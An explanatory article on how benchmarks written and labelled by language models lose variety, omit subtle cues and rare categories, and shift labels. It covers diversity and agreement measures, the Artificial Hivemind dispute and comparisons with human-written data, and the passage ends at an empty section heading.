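# Homogenisation and abstraction-level bias in benchmarks written and checked by language models, and what human adjudication can correct

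## How language models came to write and check benchmark data

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to many language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare the scores. Companies quote those scores when they release a model. GSM8K, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of grade-school maths word problems, and a model earns a point if its final answer matches the one on record. The score matters because people take it as a sign of a broader ability to reason through several steps of mathematics.

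A benchmark consists of items, such as questions, passages or dialogues, and most items have a label, the answer or category that counts as correct. Experts, students and paid crowdworkers used to supply both, but language models increasingly do so. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences and found that 31.2% drew items from a language model. The sample stops in 2024, so the share is probably higher now. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) describes the same shift, from expert curation to joint work by people and models, and treats fully automatic benchmarks as the next step.

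A generated benchmark is one whose items or labels come wholly or partly from a model. It can pass every check on its individual items and still differ from what people would have written. The questions may resemble one another, rare cases and faint signals may be missing, and the labels may settle at the level of generality the model tends to use. Following a single item from start to finish helps show where these problems could arise.

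### From a document to a scored question

*YourBench* (2025), a system that builds a test from any documents a user supplies, follows the usual steps. It first instructs a language model to ignore leftover web clutter, take notes on the key points and summarise the document in three to five sentences. It also cuts the document into chunks. Several language models then write questions about the chunks, each with a proposed answer and a citation of the supporting text.

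Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, built a similar pipeline and included an example of its output. The source was a passage about French victories over the British in North America in 1756 and 1757. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote a question asking in which year French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg, offered the four years from 1755 to 1758 as choices, and correctly marked 1757 as the answer. The question repeats the source sentence almost word for word, so a reader with the passage could answer it by matching strings.

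YourBench then automatically compares each citation with the source text and drops questions whose citations do not match it closely enough. It also removes near-duplicates and has other models judge the remaining questions. The next step is human review, in which a person accepts, rejects or edits what the model has drafted. YourBench makes this step optional. If two people disagree about a label, the disagreement can be settled by adjudication, in which a further human decision becomes the recorded label. There is much more room for disagreement about whether a comment is hostile to immigrants than about the Louisbourg question.

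The last step is scoring. Multiple-choice answers need only an exact match. For free-text answers, many builders use another model to compare the tested model's answer with the reference answer and judge whether it is good enough.

For YourBench, three raters judged each of 2,000 questions made this way, and the majority found about 85% of them valid, leaving roughly 300 that were not. The raters could see the model's own answer while they judged, which may have made some of them more lenient than if they had worked out the answer alone. Nobody went back to settle the questions on which raters disagreed, so the 85% reflects majority opinion without adjudication.

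### Writing, labelling and validating

A model can do three jobs in such a pipeline, and each affects the data differently.

A language model can write a benchmark's items, as in the Louisbourg example. Anthropic had models write tests of other models' behaviour as early as 2022. A model can also label items that people wrote. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mark which ones were hostile to immigrants. A model that does either of these jobs is a generator. A validator is a model that accepts, rejects or scores items before they enter the benchmark. Many projects now pair the two in a routine known as generate-and-filter.

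In practice, the jobs of writing, answering and grading items can overlap. Zheng and colleagues had six models (eight for one of their test sets) write 16,669 items across computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. A panel of ten or twelve models answered them, and filtering by format rules, panel results and a model acting as quality judge cut the collection to 14,893. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and answered items, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the open-ended answers.

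Validation by a language model can also affect which items a benchmark contains, even when people supply all the labels. Before any human labelling began, Hakimi and colleagues used a Llama model to cut their corpus from 277,902 comments to the 25,974 it classified as relevant to immigration. They drew 5,000 comments from that pool for crowdworkers to label, using GPT-5.2's provisional labels to set the balance between hostile and harmless ones. To test whether the filter had removed relevant comments, they gave 500 discarded comments to GPT-5.2, which found no reference to immigration in any of them. They note that a check by people would have been stronger.

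### Why builders hand over the work

The obvious reason to use language models is that they cost less than human annotators. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents per human label and a tenth of a cent per label from GPT-5.2. Using YourBench to rebuild parts of MMLU, a popular multiple-choice knowledge test, cost under $15 in model use. Majurski and Matuszek spent about $16 on an average run with their most expensive model, half on writing the test and half on evaluating with it.

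Using a model may not always save this much. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers a more intricate task, identifying which feature of a product or service a review praises or criticises. Three crowdworker labels for one example cost £0.41. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most about a quarter of a cent, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost around 36 cents, close to the crowdworkers' price. A benchmark builder who wants the strongest model and a lot of reasoning per item may save very little.

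Speed matters too, though crowdworkers in the same sentiment project finished each study within two days, compared with several weeks for students. Experts are scarce, and for some subjects and languages the team has hardly any. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a case study of Icelandic, describes builders who produce tests in languages they do not speak, by machine translation or by having a model write question-answer pairs from sources such as Wikipedia. The Icelandic error analysis found clear differences between those benchmarks and those that people wrote or translated, especially where nobody had corrected the output.

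Benchmarks also have to be replaced when they saturate, which happens when the best models all score near the ceiling and the gaps between them are too small to distinguish from noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread among the top five models with the statistical uncertainty of their scores on 60 benchmarks, and found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 42.9%. If a benchmark lasts two years and experts take a year to write it, there is a strong incentive to use a language model that can write a new one overnight.

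The new benchmark may not last any longer than the old one. In the same study, expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of similar age. Fully synthetic benchmarks had shown little saturation, but they were too recent to support much of a conclusion. Larger test sets tended to saturate less, which favours cheap generation, provided that the extra items add something the first ones lacked.

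### What agreement between annotators measures

Many labels cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Instead, several people usually label the same items independently, and inter-annotator agreement measures how often their labels match. The raw percentage of matches overstates the annotators' reliability when one label is much more common than the rest, because two people who choose "valid" for nearly every item will usually agree even if they don't read the questions.

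Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance, a formula that *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* writes out as:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two annotators each pick the common label 85% of the time, then by chance alone they would both pick it on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the items and both pick the rare one on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Their expected agreement is therefore 0.745. If they actually agree on 90% of items, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

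Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score sharply. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the case of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those 53 shared verdicts were "yes". With the same 53 agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", it rose to 0.77. A low kappa may therefore reflect careless annotators or a rare category.

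For the same reason, the agreement figure for YourBench, 0.71, cannot be compared directly with a kappa. It is a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which used diagnoses of personality disorders, found that AC1 stayed close to the raw percentage while kappa varied with how common the diagnosis was. For the two annotators above, AC1 would be about 0.87, compared with a kappa of 0.61. Most YourBench questions counted as valid, so a kappa on the same votes would presumably be below 0.71.

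Agreement is easier to interpret when someone relabels the data without seeing the earlier labels. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert do this for 120 comments. The expert matched the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.73, while pairs of crowdworkers had an average kappa of 0.47. That is decent evidence that the majority label was better than any one person's. But this method compares annotators only with each other, so if they all miss a sarcastic aside, their shared mistake counts as agreement.

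### Correct labels and valid scores

A benchmark score can mislead even when every label is right, because the items may measure something other than what the benchmark is named for. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability or tendency that the benchmark's makers say it measures. It concerns how a score is interpreted, so checking that individual answers are correct cannot establish it.

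Builders often don't argue that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and even using realistic tasks could count as evidence. Of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

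In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept rank models in the same order. For safety concepts, the rankings often matched only weakly. Accuracy on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. Weak correlation alone does not prove a test invalid, since two tests can define bias differently and both be reasonable. But BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model, and a model might do well on it largely by being good at reasoning, even if BBQ's answer key contains no errors.

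### Errors in items and biases in collections

Someone can find an error by reading the item that contains it, and can fix it without changing the other items. A bias in the collection is different because it can exist even when every item is correct.

Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Such a sample can be unrepresentative even if each item is sound. Their example is the AIME, a mathematics exam that language models had no part in writing. Students sit it without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. The answers are correct, but a model's score on the exam would still be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers.

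Suppose a fifth of the questions people write on some subject depend on a subtle clue, but only 2% of a generator's questions do. A model that gets 95% of the plain questions right and 50% of the subtle ones scores 86% on the human benchmark (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50) and about 94% on the generated one. A reviewer could check and approve every generated question individually without reducing that eight-point gap. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have to ask which questions were missing.

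*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the validity and diversity of generated data as separate dimensions, each with its own measures. A generator can do well on one and poorly on the other. Among the generators in the YourBench evaluation, OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 0.96, and the lowest diversity score, 0.26, so a builder who chose a generator by checking questions one at a time would have picked the model whose questions varied least.

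## Why generated items resemble one another, and how to measure it

Much of what makes a language model's questions reliable also tends to make them alike, which helps explain why o3-mini's questions were both the most often valid and the least varied. In the extreme form of this similarity, which researchers call mode collapse, the model keeps returning a few outputs when many others would have been just as good.

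### One prompt, many draws

A benchmark builder who wants 1,000 questions will usually send the model the same instruction many times, perhaps with a different passage each time. The model has no record of the questions it wrote in earlier calls, whereas a person writing a tenth question about a passage remembers the other nine and will probably try something new. Each call is an independent draw from a probability distribution, so if a few kinds of question have most of the probability, the model will keep producing them. A new passage changes the topic, but the form of the question may stay the same because the instruction does.

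*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide. Suppose a model writes one of three questions about a passage, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Two independent responses then coincide with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

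Sampling settings can raise that figure. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to its probability, and builders often restrict the choice to avoid garbled text. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up a set share of the probability, such as 90%. The other common setting, temperature (T), raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If we treat the three questions as single choices, a temperature of 0.5 turns 50%, 30% and 20% into about 66%, 24% and 11%, and the collision probability rises to 0.50. At a temperature of 0, the model writes the first question every time.

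Raising the temperature does not always undo this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts where every option should have come up equally often. On some prompts, the gap in log-probability between two options exceeded 14 nats, which means one was over a million times as likely as the other. A temperature of 2 would halve a 14-nat gap, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

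### Preference training and typical answers

Sampling settings can only sharpen or flatten the distribution a model already has. Much of the narrowing of that distribution happens earlier, when a company turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. The company first trains the model on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then on human judgments about which responses are better.

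Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who make those judgments. Psychologists have long known that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward that the model learns from has two parts:

reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability of the text under the base model

A positive α means that raters give typical text extra credit. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters still gave higher helpfulness scores to the one that a base model found more likely. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both were highly statistically significant.

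The next step is a short derivation. Preference training maximises the reward but charges a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to

(base probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and drops out, leaving the base model's probability raised to a power above 1. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the three questions go from 50%, 30% and 20% to 66%, 24% and 11%, the same effect as halving the temperature. If β is a third of α, the power is 4 and the split becomes 87%, 11% and 2%. A passage used to write a benchmark usually supports many questions of about the same quality, so even a mild bias toward typical questions can determine which one the model writes.

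This may not explain all of the loss in diversity. Correctness is only part of usefulness, and likely text may also be clearer, in which case some of the measured α is a reasonable preference for clarity. Much of the loss can also occur before preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested Tulu 3 models on a poem-writing task at successive stages of training. The base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score was 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the total loss came before preference training. Other work that Skobelev and colleagues review found that the stage with the largest drop differs between model families.

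### Wording, structure and content

One prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* asks for a short story that begins "Without a goodbye". Three stories written with ordinary prompting share wording in their openings, where a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. They also share a structure, in which a man named Liam then goes through the objects or places she left behind. Their content is the same too, since all three are about the loss of a romantic partner, though only one includes a farewell note.

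Benchmark items can differ in wording and still test the same thing. Twenty arithmetic problems might feature different people and different fruit while all asking for one addition followed by one subtraction. Two history questions might share almost no words but both require the date of the same battle. A filter for repeated phrases would miss both cases, though a model that can answer one item in either group can probably answer the others.

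Different measures detect different kinds of similarity. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. "In which year did France win?" and "In which year did Britain win?" contain 12 words, 7 of them distinct, for a ratio of 0.58. If the second question were "Who commanded the fleet at Louisbourg?", the ratio would be 1. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so only samples of equal length can be compared fairly. Related measures count distinct pairs of words or, like chrF@K, overlapping strings of characters, but all of these measures miss paraphrases.

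Mean pairwise embedding similarity is meant to measure how similar items are in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A set's score is the average cosine over every pair of items, which for 50 items means 1,225 pairs. However, shared topic, format and tone raise the cosine as well as shared ideas. The average also hides how similarity is distributed, so a set with one dominant idea and a few outliers can score the same as a set in which everything is moderately similar.

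The effective number of ideas deals with content more directly. Someone labels each item with its main idea, computes the share p of each idea, and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Suppose a generator writes 100 questions about a hospital, 80 on drug doses and 5 each on consent, diagnosis, discharge and infection. The entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 4 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.778, so the effective number of topics is exp(0.778), or about 2.2. This means the set is about as varied as one with 2.2 equally common topics. With 20 questions on each topic, the effective number would be 5. Skobelev and colleagues use a related measure, one divided by the collision probability, which gives rare topics less weight and is about 1.5 here.

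An effective number near 2 could also come from two ideas with 50 questions each, so it helps to report the share of the most common one alongside it. The result also depends on the labeller. Someone who files "river", "tide" and "ocean" under "water" will find fewer ideas than someone who labels them separately.

### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model they tested. In 79% of cases, the mean similarity among one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were also close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. If this similarity reflects shared ideas, a benchmark builder who uses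 several generators to get more variety may gain less than expected.

Researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 1,250 responses. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the responses appeared to form just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and re-analysed responses that the original team shared with them. The two clusters did not hold up. A two-dimensional map captured only 25–41% of the variation in the new embeddings, and three clustering methods applied to the full data all found more than two groups. They then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each of 750 new responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in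 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses offered several metaphors.)

This correction does not make the models look much more varied. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but much of that came from 132 responses that listed several options. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, the effective number fell to 1.86 and the river's share rose to 85.1%. In the original team's data, from 43 models, the river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in 3.3%. One idea dominated, and many others appeared rarely. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor guide to how models behave in general.

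Their more important objection is about what counts as high similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that, because they share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on whether Schaeffer and colleagues used labels or clustering to identify different ideas.

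Under this stricter comparison, the models still seem to repeat ideas, though less than the first comparison suggested. In the original study, 61.2% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8 even under min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for different-idea pairs. Even the stricter figure may partly reflect a writing style that all the models share, since every response in it came from a model.

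### How much variety prompting recovers

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that the remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially since a re-analysis of min-p's own human evaluations found no gain in diversity. They tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, all of which spread the embeddings out. The most effective one, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, raised effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the responses use, from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models together.

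The ideas changed less. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. However, the share of responses it could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to just under 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rise in an embedding measure alone would therefore be weak evidence that a benchmark's items now test more things.

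Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend verbalized sampling, which means asking the model for several responses in one call, each with its probability. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a typical distribution, which contains some variety. In creative writing, this method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over ordinary prompting. On the poem task, the preference-trained model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with verbalized sampling and 23.8% with ordinary prompts.

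Part of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once, since the model then generates each answer with the earlier ones in its context. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were on a scale from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, asking for a plain list 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. For stories, the plain list scored 2.76, barely above ordinary prompting at 2.74, while verbalized sampling reached 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many correct answers, allowing up to 100 answers. A prompt that asked for all the correct answers covered 92.8% of them, but also asking for probabilities lowered the figure to 87.2%.

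Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested the method on exam-style items. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each prompting method, then trained smaller models on the questions. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks. Questions from ordinary prompting lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%. A good training set need not be a good benchmark, but the result suggests that the extra variety was partly in the mathematics and not only in names and numbers.

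### Comparing generated data with human data

Neither side of the Hivemind dispute knows how varied people's answers would have been. The metaphor of time as a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and most people asked for a metaphor about time might also choose it. Homogenisation means a loss of variety relative to human-authored data for the same task, so measuring it requires answers from people who did that task under similar conditions. Such answers are getting harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

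Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, took their human baseline from 263 Lithuanian employees who completed a 68-item questionnaire about their work in spring 2020, before chatbots were common. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these people, including details such as age, education and job, and had each model answer the questionnaire as each person would. They then used a simple classifier to tell the synthetic respondents from the real ones. Its performance was measured by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random synthetic respondent as more likely to be synthetic than a random human. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The median across the models was 0.99 and the lowest was 0.97.

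The same classifier could not detect simulated respondents produced by two statistical generators that used no language model (AUC 0.39 and 0.52). These generators had an advantage because they were fitted to the human answers and reproduced their patterns, but the result shows that the classifier did not simply flag all artificial data.

The models' answers seem to have been distinguishable from people's in large part because they varied less. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers across items was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people, and the models used the ends of the scale less and its midpoint more. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used synthetic respondents to predict how real employees rated their own performance, the predictions were on average worse than giving everyone the mean. Averaging the answers of all 37 models produced a sample that resembled the human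 data less than any single model's did, because it removed still more of the variation between people. A benchmark builder would pool items from several models rather than average them, which would do less damage, but the audit found that the models' answers resembled one another about as much as they resembled people's.

That study examined answers to one questionnaire in one country, not benchmark questions. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a closer case. They had four models write 1,024 questions each about Wikipedia passages and compared them with human-written questions from TriviaQA, by trivia enthusiasts, and HotpotQA, by crowdworkers. GPT-4o sorted the questions into ten types. The table below shows the effective number of types, calculated by applying the entropy formula to the published percentages.

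| Questions | Identity or attribution | Description or explanation | Effective number of types | Standard deviation of length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (people) | 34.2% | 3.0% | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| HotpotQA (people) | 39.7% | 1.5% | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 12.9% | 27.1% | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.8% | 29.4% | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2% | 37.1% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 44.7% | 5.1 | 4.0 |

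The models' questions varied less in length than the human ones, and this held across three wordings of the prompt. In variety of question type, all four models fell between the two human sets. But the mix of types differed. People mostly asked who did something or which thing it was, while far more of the models' questions called for explanations. The generated questions also drew on the whole passage fairly evenly, while the crowdworkers concentrated on its beginning. A benchmark builder who measured only the variety of question types would find no homogenisation here and would miss the shift towards explanations.

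The models' conditions only loosely matched those of the human writers. HotpotQA's writers had to combine several paragraphs, and the models worked from other passages at a temperature of 0. Even so, the two human datasets differ so much that either one alone would be an unreliable standard. If the comparison had used only TriviaQA, every model would have looked more varied than people.

Skobelev and colleagues also found that models can be either less or more varied than people. They compared four small open models with human answers to three large social surveys and with human solutions to programming problems. They used the collision ratio, which is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On the surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On the programming problems,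 where the measure was code similarity, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some of the models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. That is encouraging, but it requires human items, and benchmark builders often use a generator because they lack them.

### What repetition costs in precision

Repetitive items make a benchmark less informative about a model, even when every item is valid. The usual standard error assumes that items are independent. If 20 questions test the same fact in slightly different words, a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right, so the 20 results provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones.

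Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. For groups of m items, with a correlation ρ between the results of items in the same group, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For example, a benchmark of 1,000 items in 50 groups of 20, with a within-group correlation of 0.3, has a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. It therefore carries as much information as 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149, independent items. For a model that scores 70%, the standard error rises from 1.45 percentage points to 3.75. The 95% margin of error rises from about 3 points either way to more than 7, which is larger than many of the gaps between leading models.

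More items from the same generator may barely help. If the builder doubles the benchmark by writing 20 more questions for each of the 50 groups, the effective size rises only from 149 to 157. However many questions the builder adds to these groups, the effective size can't exceed 50 / 0.3, or about 167. Adding 50 new groups of 20 questions instead would double it to 299. Generating more questions for existing groups is very easy, but adding new groups depends on finding new material or new kinds of question.

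The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and measures of textual similarity cannot give the real value, because questions that look alike may differ greatly in difficulty and questions that look unrelated may depend on the same skill. A builder can estimate the correlation by grouping items by source passage or idea and checking whether the tested models tend to get whole groups right or wrong. The precision of a comparison between two models depends on whether the difference in their results clusters in this way, so the loss of precision may be smaller if both struggle with the same groups.

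The formula also assumes that the 50 groups are a representative sample of the subject. If the generator never writes a certain kind of question, the score can be wrong by an amount that the standard error does not include, no matter how many groups there are.

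## Subtle cues and rare categories that model annotators miss

The questions a generator never writes often depend on a slight cue, such as a hesitation, an ironic aside or a detail that has little to do with the topic. Cue omission occurs when a model writes an item without the faint, implicit or rare signals that people would include, or overlooks signals that people would notice when it labels human text.

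Suppose a benchmark builder wants messages from patients who are reluctant to see a doctor. (This example and the next are constructed.) A person might write, "It's probably nothing, but my daughter made the appointment." A generator might write, "I feel anxious about seeing a doctor after a bad experience." Both messages fit the request, but the generated one states the reluctance outright, while a model under test has to infer it from the first.

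Suppose a real patient writes in a survey, "The new doctor is very polite. I bring my sister along now," and a model labels the comment "satisfied". A person might wonder why the sister has started coming and label it "wary". Because the cue is still in the text, another reader can find it and correct the label. If a model had generated the comment and left out the cue, relabelling could not restore it.

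### What generated conversations lack

*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) compared 240 generated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. In the generated conversations, a language model played the person seeking help, using a profile of 21 attributes that included age, sex, education and mental health. GPT-5.4 read each conversation and listed the attributes it revealed, finding an average of 9.03 per generated conversation and 9.11 per real one.

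The real sessions and the generated conversations revealed very different things about the speaker. The speaker's sex was apparent in 86% of the real sessions but 25% of the generated conversations, and age in 88% and 47%. People often reveal such things in passing, through a pronoun or a mention of their family. The generated patients talked about their symptoms instead, and the severity of their depression was apparent in 86% of their conversations, compared with 27% of the real sessions. Some of the missing detail may be due to the prompt, which instructed the model to treat personal information as private, although the generated patients still volunteered their symptoms. The real patients were also talking to a counsellor, who may have asked their age.

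Generated speakers also tend to be more agreeable than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the role of the customer in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents in which a language model normally plays that role. The models were too cooperative and too uniform. They gave all their details early, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to push back.

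To measure the gap, the researchers compared how often people and models did each thing:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (model's rate + people's rate)

If people complain in 10% of their messages, a model that complains in either 5% or 20% gets a similarity score of 67, so a low score alone doesn't show that a cue is missing. On communication style, which includes politeness and wordiness, separate groups of people scored 87 against one another. The closest of the 16 models in the main results scored 61, and more capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

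*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found a similar lack of friction in group conversations, where models used significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than people did. Less friction doesn't always make a test easier. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated customers on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest.

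### How people and models err when they label

In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice cues in human-written text. They gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures, asked which of 115 features each ritual had, and compared the models' answers with an expert's.

Only about 16% of the features were present, so a model that marked everything absent would be right 84% of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's "present" marks that are correct) with recall (the share of present features that it finds):

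F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that marks everything absent has an F1 of 0. The best average across the 115 features was 0.41.

One expert labelled nearly all of those features, so those labels can't be used to measure agreement between people. Pairs of people independently coded six other features, all kinds of synchronised behaviour such as singing or marching in unison. The average kappa was 0.57 between people and 0.23 between models.

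Weak models probably account for part of this difference. Llama 3.2, a very small model, marked features as present in nearly all cases. An annotator who always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0 with everyone. If all seven models counted equally and the six pairs that included Llama had a kappa of 0, the other 15 pairs would average about 0.32, still well below the human figure.

The human coders and most of the models also erred in opposite directions. The coders marked an absent feature as present only 4% of the time but missed 51% of the features that were present, so people often overlook faint cues too. Most of the models marked too many features, especially in long texts. In the 115-feature set, each standard-deviation increase in log length cut a model's odds of correctly rejecting an absent feature by 42%. A long passage presumably contains more words that a model associates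 with a feature, whether or not the feature is there.

Applying a rare category's label too often can hide the category as effectively as failing to apply it. If half the rituals labelled "marching" contain no marching, the label no longer distinguishes the few that do.

### The same verdict on different grounds

A model can also miss a cue and still give the right label. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 items from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88–89% of them.

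In one item, someone asks whether a driver is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver says no, because the car is stolen. All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. The models seem to have based their classification on the theft, the most striking fact in the item, rather than on whether the excuse affects the duty to pay.

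This pattern held across the items about duties and excuses. People chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while those three models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. When naming the moral principles involved, people chose promise-keeping most often, at 26.9%, and the models chose it much less.

Comparing labels doesn't reveal this because a label records only the verdict. Annotators can judge an excuse unreasonable for different reasons and still give it the same label. The difference would show up in cases where the reasons conflict, such as a broken promise that harms and offends nobody, so a benchmark with few such cases can't show which reason a model responds to. If a benchmark builder had models record their reasons as well, promise-keeping would appear less often than it does in people's judgments.

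People also disagreed with each other about the reasons. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of principles both annotators chose divided by the number at least one chose. On duties, the overlap was 0.235 between people and models and 0.265 between one person and another. On everyday wrongdoing, the figures were 0.350 and 0.420. The shift in the overall mix of reasons is therefore better evidence of a difference between people and models than the low overlap is. But that evidence comes from only five annotators with similar Central European backgrounds, and the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

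### Errors that depend on the content

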